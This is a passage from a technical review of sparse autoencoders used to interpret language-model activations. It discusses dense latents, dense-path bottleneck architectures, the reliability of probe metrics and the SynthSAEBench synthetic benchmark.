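where e is a latent's encoder direction and d is its atom. If the encoders have a cosine of −0.95 and the atoms −0.96, for example, the score is 0.91. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but they found no such duplicates. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens. The same trend held for TopK and for JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU with a learned threshold for each latent, and in both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

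This agrees with Dorrell's solution and makes an older explanation less likely. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also found opposing latents and conjectured that they were a sign of failed optimisation, with one latent cancelling spurious activations of the other. One latent can cancel the other only if both fire on the same token. If their encoder directions are exactly opposite and equally long, their pre-activations are w'x + c₁ and −w'x + c₂. These are both positive only when w'x is between −c₁ and c₂, which is possible only if c₁ + c₂ is positive.

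In Gemma 2 2B, the subspaces spanned by latents active on more than 20 percent of tokens largely overlap across layers 0 to 4, and again across layers 10 to 22. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so random training noise is unlikely to produce this overlap. Sun and colleagues found almost no overlap when they compared 100 random non-dense latents per layer, but this control is weak because two random selections would mostly contain different features even if every layer had the same dictionary.

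### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2, into six classes.

| Class | What the latents represent | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | The topic currently active in a particular text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
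| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder's length in the last 10 singular directions of the output matrix |
| Alphabet | Next tokens that share a first letter | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Area under the ROC curve above 0.75 |
| PCA | The first principal component | Cosine above 0.75 |

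These classes are evidence against a subspace without preferred axes, but some are much stronger evidence than others. A correlation of 0.4 with position doesn't show that a latent is aligned with a position axis. If position were spread equally over five independent coordinates of equal variance, each would have a correlation of about 0.45 with it. Sun and colleagues found latents for sentence and paragraph position hard to tell apart, and suggest that some may combine the two.

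The context-binding latents are even weaker evidence. To identify them, Sun and colleagues steered the model along each direction of an antipodal pair and had a second language model judge which of the pair's topics the resulting text resembled. For one pair at layer 12, the judge gave an unclear verdict in 4.3 percent of cases when it was given examples from the same text, but in 71.1 percent when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction marks whichever topic is active. But if a dense subspace encodes topics, almost any direction in it will separate the topics of a single text, so arbitrary axes in the subspace could also produce this result.

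The nullspace latents have a clearer function. They align with the smallest singular directions of the output matrix, which converts the last layer's activation into next-token scores. These directions hardly affect the scores, yet latents aligned with them make up 40 percent of the dense latents at layer 25. Removing the directions of some nullspace latents changed the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions much more than removing those of random latents. For the pair with the largest effect, the change shrank when Sun and colleagues held the model's normalisation factor fixed, so the model seems to use this direction to control its confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

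The alphabet latents look more like unusually frequent features than like axes of a dense subspace. Their antipodality scores vary widely, and they are dense only in the last layer. At layer 25, 21 of the 114 alphabet latents are dense. These make up 20 percent of all dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents in total. Each dense latent fires on more than 10 percent of tokens, so on average at least 10 are active per token.

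One antipodal pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, but no other dense latent has a large part of its length in the span of even the top five components. The dense latents are therefore not simply copies of the highest-variance directions. Together, the six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

### Could mixed sparse features look like a dense subspace?

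A rival explanation, which needs no dense subspace, is that an autoencoder allowed fewer active latents than there are active features can lower its error by mixing features that occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrate this on synthetic data with five perpendicular features, each active on 40 percent of samples, so that two were active on average. When the autoencoder also had exactly two active latents on average, it learned all five features. When they reduced that average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the latents for the four features correlated with the fifth moved away from their correct directions. Each gained a component of the fifth feature with the same sign as the correlation.

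A calculation from their proof shows why. Suppose feature f₁ is active alone on 40 percent of samples, f₁ and f₂ are active together on another 40 percent, and neither is active on the rest. Each feature has strength 1 when active, and only one latent may fire. If that latent's atom is f₁, the autoencoder misses f₂ whenever it occurs, and the average squared error is 0.4. An atom in the direction 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ reduces the error to 0.154.

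The previous section described this effect for two equally strong atoms, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove it for any number of perpendicular features. If the atom of an active feature i tilts by ε towards a feature j that is present but has no active latent, the squared error on that sample falls by about 2εmᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the features' strengths. On all other samples, the error rises only in proportion to ε². In a test with 50 features, an average of 11 of them active, an autoencoder limited to five active latents had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit.

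Too few latents can have a similar effect. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes narrow autoencoders that mix correlated features because reconstructing several features imperfectly gives a lower loss than reconstructing only one perfectly. In a test with anti-correlated features, a stronger l1 penalty did not stop the mixing, but an autoencoder with enough latents learned the true features.

Mixing features could plausibly create dense latents, since a mixed latent can fire when any of its features is active. If ten features each fire independently on 3 percent of tokens, a latent that fires whenever any of them is active would fire on 26 percent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't discuss dense latents as such, but Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy aggregates of sparse features.

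The conditions for mixing may also be common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that an autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B should have about 200 to 250 active latents per token, whereas most public autoencoders have fewer than 100. They base the estimate on two measures. The first is the average absolute cosine between atoms, which was lowest at the correct number of active latents in synthetic data. The second is how well small groups of latents detect known concepts. They caution that the first measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the exact optimum.

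### Does the removal experiment decide between them?

The removal experiment is strong evidence against training creating dense latents regardless of the data, but it does not rule out that dense latents are mixtures of sparse features. If they are, removing their subspace also removes much of the features that were mixed, which are likely to be the frequent, correlated ones. The remaining features are rarer, so they are less likely to form a dense latent even if the autoencoder still mixes them.

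Removing directions that are active on many tokens also reduces the number of active features, so the same limit on active latents may now be sufficient without mixing features. The observed result would then be consistent with the rival explanation too.

The control doesn't separate these possibilities, because it matches the number of latents removed but, as far as Sun and colleagues report, not the variance removed. A feature that is active on 30 percent of tokens has 21 times the variance of one that is active on 1 percent, if both have the same fixed strength when active. The control may therefore have removed much less of the variance in the activations. A better control would remove sparse directions that contain as much variance as the dense subspace.

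Sun and colleagues found some evidence against the rival explanation when they varied the number of active latents and the dictionary size at layer 12. The first principal component's antipodal pair persisted, and the number of such latents didn't increase significantly. They studied the other classes at only one sparsity and one dictionary size per layer, so the evidence for those is weaker.

The two explanations can both be true. If a dense subspace uses 24 of 50 active latents, the remaining 26 may be too few for the sparse features, which then start to mix. The tilting argument also applies to dense directions. If a dense coefficient is too small for the autoencoder to keep but tends to be positive when a certain feature fires, tilting that feature's atom towards the dense direction reduces the error. If the coefficient averages zero on those tokens, the effect cancels to first order.

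Training autoencoders with increasing numbers of active latents could help show whether latents mix sparse features or cover a true dense coordinate. Latents that mix sparse features should split into rarer ones once enough latents can fire. An antipodal pair that covers a true dense coordinate should remain, and each of its latents should fire on closer to 50 percent of tokens, because smaller dense coefficients would pass the threshold.

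## How do autoencoders with a dense path work, and what have they shown on language models?

An autoencoder with a dense path reconstructs part of each activation without the sparse code. Deng and colleagues built one that closely follows the model X = UV' + DS. They placed a small linear bottleneck in parallel with two existing kinds of sparse autoencoder and tested the combinations on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

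### A linear bottleneck beside the sparse code

A bottleneck of rank r uses one matrix, W, to read r numbers from the activation and another, U, to turn them back into a vector. Combined with a sparse autoencoder, it gives

v̂ = Wx

s = σ(W_enc(x − Uv̂ − b) + c)

x̂ = Uv̂ + Ds + b

Training adjusts all the matrices and biases together to reduce ‖x − x̂‖². The function σ limits how many entries of s are non-zero, but nothing limits the entries of v̂. The encoder's input here is x − UWx, the part of x that the bottleneck leaves over, which matches Deng and colleagues' description of a path that absorbs dense structure before the sparse reconstruction. The encoder could instead take x directly. Because x − UWx is linear in x, both encoders can produce the same codes, although training may lead to different ones.

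Only the rank r restricts the dense path. If r equalled m, UW could be the identity matrix, and the path would copy every activation and leave nothing for the dictionary to learn. If r is too small, some dense directions stay in the sparse code. If it is too large, the path can also absorb frequent features that belong in the dictionary. Deng and colleagues' main results use a rank of 24, about 1 percent of the 2,304 dimensions. At that rank the path has 110,592 weights, compared with about 75 million in a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents. To check a choice of r, an analyst could raise it step by step and see whether the newest directions are still active on most tokens.

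The two base architectures are BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK selects active latents across a whole batch, so some tokens get more than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's code doesn't depend on the rest of its batch.

A Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct the activation several times, using first a small group of latents and then larger groups that contain it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that this pushes the early latents towards general features and leaves the specific ones to later latents. With a bottleneck in every reconstruction, the loss becomes

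Σᵢ ‖x − Uv̂ − Dᵢsᵢ − b‖²

where Dᵢ and sᵢ contain only the latents in the i-th group. The smallest group would otherwise have to cover the dense subspace first, since the largest errors lie there. The bottleneck frees those latents for other features.

### Fewer dense latents

The bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84 percent. Much of this reduction follows from the design, since the bottleneck represents dense directions without reducing sparsity. The removal experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this explanation, because few dense latents formed after they deleted the dense subspace from the activations. The reduction shows that 24 linear directions can replace most of what the dense latents did, but not that those latents represented a true dense subspace, since the bottleneck could also absorb frequent sparse features.

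Deng and colleagues identify the part the dense path absorbs with the top principal components and with outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with unusually large values. This is also close to what we would expect from the design, because a linear bottleneck trained alone to minimise squared error learns the subspace of the top r principal components. Adding a sparse code changes that solution only to the extent that the code can account for some of the variance instead.

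High variance doesn't imply density, however. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the models they examined, the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, its share fell from 97 percent to 3 percent when they excluded the first position of each text.

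A rare signal can have as much variance as a dense one. For example, a coordinate that equals 300 on one token in 128 and 0 on the others has a variance of about 700, roughly the same as a coordinate that varies on every token with a standard deviation of 26. A bottleneck would absorb either one, although a single sparse latent could represent the first by firing on less than 1 percent of tokens. The rare signal also violates the second incoherence condition of robust principal component analysis. Showing that the absorbed part is dense would therefore require measuring how its variance is spread over tokens.

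### Removing one principal component before training

Delisle and Tan also tested a simpler dense path. They computed the first principal component, a unit vector p, and the mean activation x̄ before training. Their autoencoder reads (I − pp')(x − x̄) and reconstructs

x̂ = x̄ + b + Ds + pp'(x − x̄)

This is a rank-one bottleneck with fixed weights. Because training can't change p, the path can't absorb additional features, but it still removes each atom's component along p, as every orthogonal path does.

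The autoencoders were TopK models with 64 active latents per token, trained on five million tokens from Wikipedia articles. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the ordinary autoencoder, without the dense path, explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained. This error barely affected the total because almost all the variance lay along the first component. Adding the dense path reduced the error outside that component by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models tested, including Gemma-2-2B.

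Part of this gain came from the extra number that the path passes on for each token. When Delisle and Tan cut the sparse code to 63 active latents to compensate, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 99.4 percent of its gain, but GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept only 68 to 80 percent. The effect could be larger in the comparison by Deng and colleagues, who match autoencoders on sparsity. If matched sparsity means equal L0, a rank-24 bottleneck adds 24 unrestricted numbers per token, or 37.5 percent more for an autoencoder with 64 active latents. A stricter control would give the ordinary autoencoder 24 more active latents.

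Delisle and Tan mainly studied whether separate training runs find the same atoms. They counted an atom as shared if the other run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero raised the language model's cross-entropy, its average error in predicting the next token. In the models where the most important latents had been unusually hard to reproduce, adding the dense path raised the share of the top 50 found in another run from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, where the problem was barely present, the share rose from 87 to 93.5 percent.

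They attribute the instability to TopK. The first component can be reconstructed by one latent aligned with p or by several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel, and TopK does not favor either solution. An l1 penalty favors the single latent because the partly aligned ones need larger coefficients. Adding this penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised the share of reproducible top latents from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. In existing dictionaries, excluding latents aligned with p from the ranking produced shares of 77.5 to 96 percent. A dense path is therefore one of several remedies for this problem.

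Separating the first component also leaves most of the dictionary's instability in place. The partly aligned latents make up only about 1 percent of the dictionary. After Delisle and Tan separated the component, the share of all latents found in another run stayed between 44 and 68 percent. If the dense component had been distorting atoms throughout the dictionary, separating it would probably have raised that share more, at least in models where it held over 90 percent of the variance.

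### Can probe metrics detect an improvement?

Deng and colleagues report that the bottleneck improved two benchmark scores on both architectures. The first, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to recognise a property such as a text's language from only a few latents. The second, targeted probe perturbation, starts with a classifier for each class, such as each profession. It finds the N latents whose removal most damages one classifier and sets them to zero. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the damage to the others.

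Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited these scores at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. He evaluated one autoencoder from Gemma Scope five times with different random seeds. The table gives the average scores and the smallest difference between two autoencoders, each evaluated once, that would be reliable at the 95 percent level. The last two rows are for a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

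| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Newer sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Newer sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |

Targeted probe perturbation is so noisy that, with 50 latents, the score would have to nearly double for a single comparison to mean much. More seriously, when Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, the architectures that Deng and colleagues used, the score with 500 latents fell as training progressed. He also compared four similar Matryoshka designs, each trained from three seeds. With 10, 20 or 100 latents removed, a different design scored highest for each seed. He concludes that researchers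 should not use targeted probe perturbation to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) identifies a bias in the formula. The score is a difference between two amounts of damage, so a method that changes the activation more can score higher without being more selective. In the paper's comparison on Gemma 3-4B, a trained sparse autoencoder scored higher than a dictionary built without training when the test removed one or two latents. The two were level at 5, 10 and 20, and the untrained dictionary scored higher at 50. A bottleneck could plausibly benefit from the same bias. If it frees active latents for class-related content, removing N latents could change the activation more, even if no individual latent matches its class better.

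Sparse probing is a more trustworthy metric, so the reported gain on it is stronger evidence, provided that the gain exceeds the differences in the table. Agreement between the two architectures adds only a little support, because if the bottleneck had no effect on a metric, noise alone would raise the score on both about a quarter of the time.

Delisle and Tan found no general gain in sparse probing from their rank-one path. With probes that used 20 latents, average accuracy across four classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. A language model's descriptions of the most important latents for Gemma-2-2B also became less accurate at predicting when those latents fire. These results suggest that any benefit to the remaining latents depends on more than separating the largest component. They don't contradict the results of Deng and colleagues, whose path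 has 24 times the rank.

### Removing the absorbed part

Deng and colleagues call the absorbed part a "computational scaffold" because the language model depends on it heavily. Removing it multiplied the cross-entropy by 7.5, whereas removing the top 24 principal directions, which span nearly the same subspace, multiplied the cross-entropy by 2.8.

Lost information alone cannot explain the first figure. Delisle and Tan measured a cross-entropy of about 3.0 nats for the intact Gemma-2-2B, and multiplying this by 7.5 gives 22.5 nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would score 12.5 nats. Unless the intact model scored below 1.7 nats on Deng and colleagues' text, removing the scaffold made it worse than uniform guessing, which means it was often confident and wrong. The same calculation gives 8.4 nats for the principal directions,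 which is still better than uniform guessing.

An oblique projection could produce this difference, though this is a hypothesis that Deng and colleagues' reported results don't test. Suppose the columns of U are perpendicular and of length one, and split an activation into its component in their span and the remainder x⊥. Removing the top principal directions leaves x⊥ alone. Subtracting the bottleneck's output, when WU = I, leaves

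x − UWx = x⊥ − UWx⊥

The extra term is zero if W = U'. Otherwise, it puts a new vector into the dense subspace, and that vector depends on the activation's other content. Exact reconstruction requires only WU = I, as derived earlier for linear dense paths, so a trained W could easily differ from U'.

In the three-dimensional example, let the dense direction be u = (0, 0, 1) and W = (3, 0, 1). The first token, (1, 0, 10), has a bottleneck output of 13u. Subtracting this output leaves (1, 0, −3), whereas an orthogonal projection would leave (1, 0, 0). Gemma rescales activations to a standard length before its later blocks use them. When both activations are scaled to length one, the dense coordinate is 0.995 before the subtraction and −0.95 after it. The intervention almost completely reverses the dense coordinate instead of removing it, which could well make a model confident and wrong.

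The two subspaces might also differ in one direction that matters a lot. Their average squared cosine would still be 0.96 if 23 of the 24 directions were identical and the last pair were perpendicular. An orthogonal projection onto the complement of U would distinguish between the explanations. The oblique projection would explain the difference if cross-entropy then rose by a factor of about 2.8, whereas the cause would have to be the subspace itself if it still rose by a factor of 7.5.

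Another result is compatible with the hypothesis. Deng and colleagues removed the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the scaffold, which multiplied the cross-entropy by 2.9, almost the same factor as for the principal directions. They interpret the gap between 2.9 and 7.5 as a sign that the scaffold's content is redundant and also spread over many other latents. But if misleading values cause much of the 7.5-fold increase, the gap is weak evidence of redundancy. Removing sparse latents also has side effects of its own. In four models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 most important latents and removed only their components outside the first principal component. This did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the latents completely, apparently because those components had been cancelling each other.

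The choice of replacement value matters even for a single direction. When Delisle and Tan set the first principal component of Gemma-2-2B to its mean, the cross-entropy rose from 3.004 to 3.188, but it rose only to 3.007 when they used the mean for each token's position. Predictions depend on the component having roughly its usual value at each position, but almost not at all on its remaining variation. A component can thus be causally necessary while carrying very little information about the text. The other 23 directions may carry more, and replacing them with their position means would show how much.

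### Does the scaffold hold the topic?

Deng and colleagues' strongest evidence that the scaffold carries meaning comes from classifying questions by topic in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The classifier was 98.7 percent accurate, but its accuracy fell to chance when they removed the scaffold. Removing 2,048 topic-aligned sparse latents left the accuracy almost unchanged.

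Whether this shows that the topic is stored in the scaffold depends on how the classifier was trained. A classifier fitted to intact activations may rely on the dense coordinates because they are large, and it can fail after an intervention shifts them, even if other directions still reveal the topic. Retraining it on the edited activations would test for this. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues for such retraining and against treating the removal of a single direction as a test of necessity. In the small language model Pythia-160M, information about parity (whether a count is odd or even) was spread so widely that lowering a probe's accuracy from 98.1 to 53.8 percent required removing 140 directions on average, and some runs hit the limit of 256 directions before accuracy fell to chance.

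The sparse-probing result also makes it unlikely that topics appear only in the scaffold. If the bottleneck had taken all the information about a text's subject, a classifier that reads only sparse latents should have become worse at similar tasks, but Deng and colleagues report an improvement. The benchmark's categories differ from MMLU's topics, so both results can hold, but together they suggest that some information of this kind remains in the sparse part.

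### Other paths around the sparsity constraint

Several related designs also let part of the activation bypass the sparse code. A transcoder predicts the output y of a model component, usually a feed-forward block, from the component's input x. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear skip connection, which gives

ŷ = Ds + Ax + b

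They report that it lowers the reconstruction error without making the latents less interpretable. Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection also includes skip transcoders.

*ReSAE* (2026) trains autoencoders at several layers of a model. For each selected layer after the first, it fits a linear regression that predicts the layer's activation from the activation at the previous selected layer, then trains the autoencoder on the part the regression does not predict. The aim is to let researchers edit several layers at once without compounding errors.

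Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, split each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a novel part. An attention mechanism computes a context direction from the earlier tokens, and the predictable part is the projection of the current activation onto this direction. The novel part is the remainder, which is perpendicular to the context direction and has a sparse code. They motivate the split by showing that the preceding 500 activations can explain up to 80 percent of the variance of the current one.

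| Design | Path | What bypasses the sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | UWx, rank 24 | Whatever 24 trained directions can best reconstruct |
| Delisle and Tan | pp'(x − x̄), rank 1 | The first principal component |
| Skip transcoder | Ax, any rank | The part of the output that is linear in the input |
| *ReSAE* | Ah + c, any rank | Everything an earlier layer predicts linearly |
| Lubana and colleagues | Projection of x onto a context direction | Content that the earlier tokens predict |

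Only the first two paths have low rank. An autoencoder can't use an unrestricted matrix A, because the identity would reconstruct x perfectly. A transcoder can use one because a feed-forward block isn't linear, so A can't reproduce it exactly. But A applies to dense and sparse features alike. If the block maps a rare feature to a different direction at proportional strength, A can reproduce that mapping completely, and no latent needs to represent the feature. The latents of a skip transcoder therefore describe the non-linear part of the computation, which may exclude many sparse features.

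The regression in *ReSAE* has a similar effect. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a feature from an earlier layer often persists unchanged. The regression removes such a feature whether it is active on every token or on one in a million. This helps in studying what each layer adds, but the part removed is a full-rank mixture of dense and sparse content.

In the method of Lubana and colleagues, the context direction changes from token to token. The predictable parts of many texts can therefore span the whole activation space, so the low-rank model doesn't describe them. For example, the predictable part can capture a document's topic, which stays predictable throughout that document even though any particular topic is absent from most documents. Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable part divides stories into events and follows the structure of ambiguous sentences,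 while the novel part works with automatic methods for describing features. However, the changing context direction may make atoms fit less accurately. If an atom fires on two tokens with different context directions, the novel part is missing a different component of the atom each time, so no single atom can match both exactly. A fixed bottleneck removes the same component at every token.

### Subspaces that are active only sometimes

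A feature can need several dimensions without being dense. Days of the week, for instance, can form a circle in activation space, which takes two dimensions but is relevant only to some tokens. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, model an activation as

x = Σᵢ Vᵢzᵢ + noise

where the columns of Vᵢ span the subspace of feature i and only a few of the vectors zᵢ are non-zero. Their autoencoder gives each latent a block of decoder directions in place of a single atom. It keeps s blocks per activation and sets the others to zero. A nuclear-norm penalty, the same convex substitute for rank as in principal component pursuit, reduces the number of dimensions that each block uses.

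They argue for blocks because ordinary latents split some features into many pieces. If an autoencoder can use only k atoms at once for a d-dimensional feature, and k < d, the number of atoms it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with (d − k)/k. If k = d, d atoms are enough. They also prove that an l1 penalty can favour the split solution over the true basis. For a single feature, a block with at least d dimensions avoids this, and the best solution is unique up to the order of the blocks and a rotation within each one. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, they report less splitting than with ordinary autoencoders, and equal or better performance with about half the training tokens.

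These blocks still take up some of the limited places in the sparse code. A 24-dimensional dense subspace would occupy one of the s places on every token if a block had 24 dimensions, or six if each had four. Both use fewer places than the roughly 24 active latents that an ordinary autoencoder needs, partly because one block can hold several coordinates. A dense path would use none of the places, but it has no gate. If it represented the plane for days of the week, it would also pass on other features' contributions to that plane on tokens unrelated to days.

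The recovery assumptions for sparse subspaces are also hard to satisfy. Dalili and Mahdavi assume that the number of active features, s, is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ now denotes the largest cosine between directions from two different feature subspaces. With 20 active features, μ must be below 0.026. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.021, and the largest cosine among thousands of such directions is several times that.

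## Do autoencoders with a dense path recover planted features better in synthetic tests?

No published experiment appears to test this directly, though the brief arXiv search behind this statement could easily have missed one. A direct test would plant sparse atoms and an always-on subspace in the same synthetic data, then compare how well autoencoders with and without a dense path recover the atoms. Deng and colleagues' abstract mentions experiments only on Gemma-2-2B. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from synthetic data with only sparse features or with features that share a small subspace.

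### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

The most detailed of these tests is SynthSAEBench, in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. The benchmark generates each activation in five steps:

1. Draw one Gaussian number per feature. A correlation matrix makes some of these numbers rise and fall together.
2. Switch on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds set the firing rates, which run from 40 percent for the most frequent feature to 0.05 percent for the rarest.
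3. Draw a strength for each active feature from a normal distribution. Its mean falls from 5 for the most frequent feature to 4 for the rarest, and negative draws become zero.
4. Apply a hierarchy, which switches some features off again and rescales others.
5. Add up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths, and add a constant bias of length 0.5.

The hierarchy has 128 trees with 85 features each: a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only when its parent fires, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The child's strength scales with the parent's, and two children of the same parent never fire together. These rules would make the lower features much rarer, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the sampling rates to compensate.

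On average, 34 features are active per sample. The feature directions are random unit vectors, which an optimisation step then pushes slightly apart. Each has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The activations have an average length of 28, the same as at layer 10 of Pythia-160M, so the bias is a tiny part of them.

### Correlated firing is not a dense component

The correlation matrix has the form FF' plus a diagonal matrix, where F has only 25 columns. It acts only on the Gaussian numbers in the first step, which determine which features fire together. It is not a planted dense subspace, though a reader could easily mistake it for one because it is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a very sparse matrix.

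With the benchmark's settings, the numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05 in absolute value. If two features outside the hierarchy each fire on 1 percent of samples and their numbers have a correlation of +0.05, they fire together on about 0.014 percent of samples, compared with 0.010 percent if they were independent.

Each of these activations is the sum of a bias and the active features, so it lacks the dense part UV' of the model X = UV' + DS.

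Correlated firing does leave weak low-rank structure in the activations. Each column of F is a shared factor that makes some features more likely to fire and others less likely, so the average activation shifts along a fixed direction as the factor changes. By a rough estimate that ignores the hierarchy, the 25 factors together predict only 2 or 3 percent of the activations' variance. This structure consists entirely of planted features, so a dense path that absorbed it would take in content that the dictionary should represent.

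Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the rank of this matrix from 1 to 100 at a fixed correlation strength, and the effect on the autoencoders was negligible. A dense subspace would behave very differently, since one with 100 dimensions and large coefficients would need about 100 active latents per sample by the earlier estimate, and these autoencoders had 25.

About 15 of the benchmark's planted features have base firing rates above 10 percent, the threshold for a dense latent. Each is still a separate feature that is absent from most samples.

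### How the benchmark measures recovery

The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because autoencoders for language models probably have fewer latents than the models have features. An autoencoder this small cannot recover all the planted features, and the benchmark's three recovery measures apply to the latents it has.

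Only 4,096 planted features can have a matched latent, so the other 12,288 don't lower the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). A random atom would have a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest planted feature, so an autoencoder with an MCC near 0.15 has learned essentially nothing.

Each latent has a nearest planted feature, and uniqueness is the number of different nearest features divided by the number of latents. If 4,096 latents have 2,048 different nearest features, uniqueness is 0.5.

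F1 measures how well a latent's firings match the occurrences of its nearest feature. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. If a feature occurs in 100 samples, and the latent fires on 90 of these and on 30 others, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90, and its F1 is 0.82.

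### Better reconstruction without better recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on 200 million samples each, with target L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds per setting. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1 scores but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. In a version with a deeper hierarchy, both fell between the Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders on reconstruction and recovery, while the standard autoencoder with an l1 penalty did poorly on every measure.

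Even the best F1 score, about 0.88, was well below what the data allow. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with the correct answers, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout can detect these features from the activations.

Overlap between the planted features helps explain why matching pursuit reconstructs so well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, and the features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other autoencoders explained less of the variance.

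This can happen when an active feature has no latent of its own. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 unrelated atoms has a cosine of about 0.14 with that feature, so adding the atom removes about 2 percent of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.24 and the reduction is nearly 6 percent. A method that searches for the best remaining atom at every step can make many such reductions without representing the missing feature.

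Chanin reported the same pattern in a follow-up blog post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. He had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 propose and run experiments on the benchmark, with occasional guidance. Five changes to the Matryoshka autoencoder raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change gave the encoder a correction step that compares the first reconstruction with the activation and adjusts the code. Using more than three such steps raised explained variance, but the latents no longer matched the planted features well.

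None of the five changes is a dense path, and the post doesn't list the ideas that failed. Chanin suspects that the search partly overfit to this one synthetic model. On language models, the correction step seemed to break at the strength that worked best on the benchmark, and his other results were inconclusive.

The post also reports a practical ceiling of about 0.87 for MCC. Chanin got this figure by training a decoder with 4,096 atoms on the true feature activations, which amounts to having a perfect encoder. The MCC falls short of 1 probably because of the mixing described earlier, in which atoms tilt towards correlated features that have no latent, such as a parent's atom towards its child.

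### What a dense path could do on this benchmark

A dense path also improves reconstruction. Setting its weights to zero gives the ordinary autoencoder, so adding the path can't raise the lowest achievable error. On SynthSAEBench, each activation consists only of planted features and a constant bias. Any reduction in error beyond what fitting the bias can provide would therefore come from features that the dictionary is supposed to hold.

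The dense path would be most likely to absorb the 15 or so features that fire on more than 10 percent of samples, and a rank of 24 would have room for all of them. Even if this lowered the cosine of 15 of the 4,096 pairs from 1 to 0, MCC, which is the average over pairs, would drop by less than 0.004. It might not drop at all, because the freed latents could learn some of the many other planted features. A researcher could then see better reconstruction and the same MCC even though the dictionary no longer contained the most frequent features.

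F1 has a different weakness in that it depends on L0. Raising an autoencoder's L0 on this benchmark increased recall and reduced precision. On data with a dense subspace, a dense path frees some of the active latents for sparse features, which has much the same effect as raising L0. The dense path could therefore raise or lower F1, depending on the starting L0, even if the atoms stayed the same. Separating this effect from a change in the atoms would require comparisons at several values of L0.

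The missing comparison would take little compute, since one autoencoder trains in 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 graphics processor. For most architectures, the variation between seeds is too small to see in the plots, so the benchmark is much better suited to detecting a small effect than the noisy scores available for language models.

### Features that share a planted subspace

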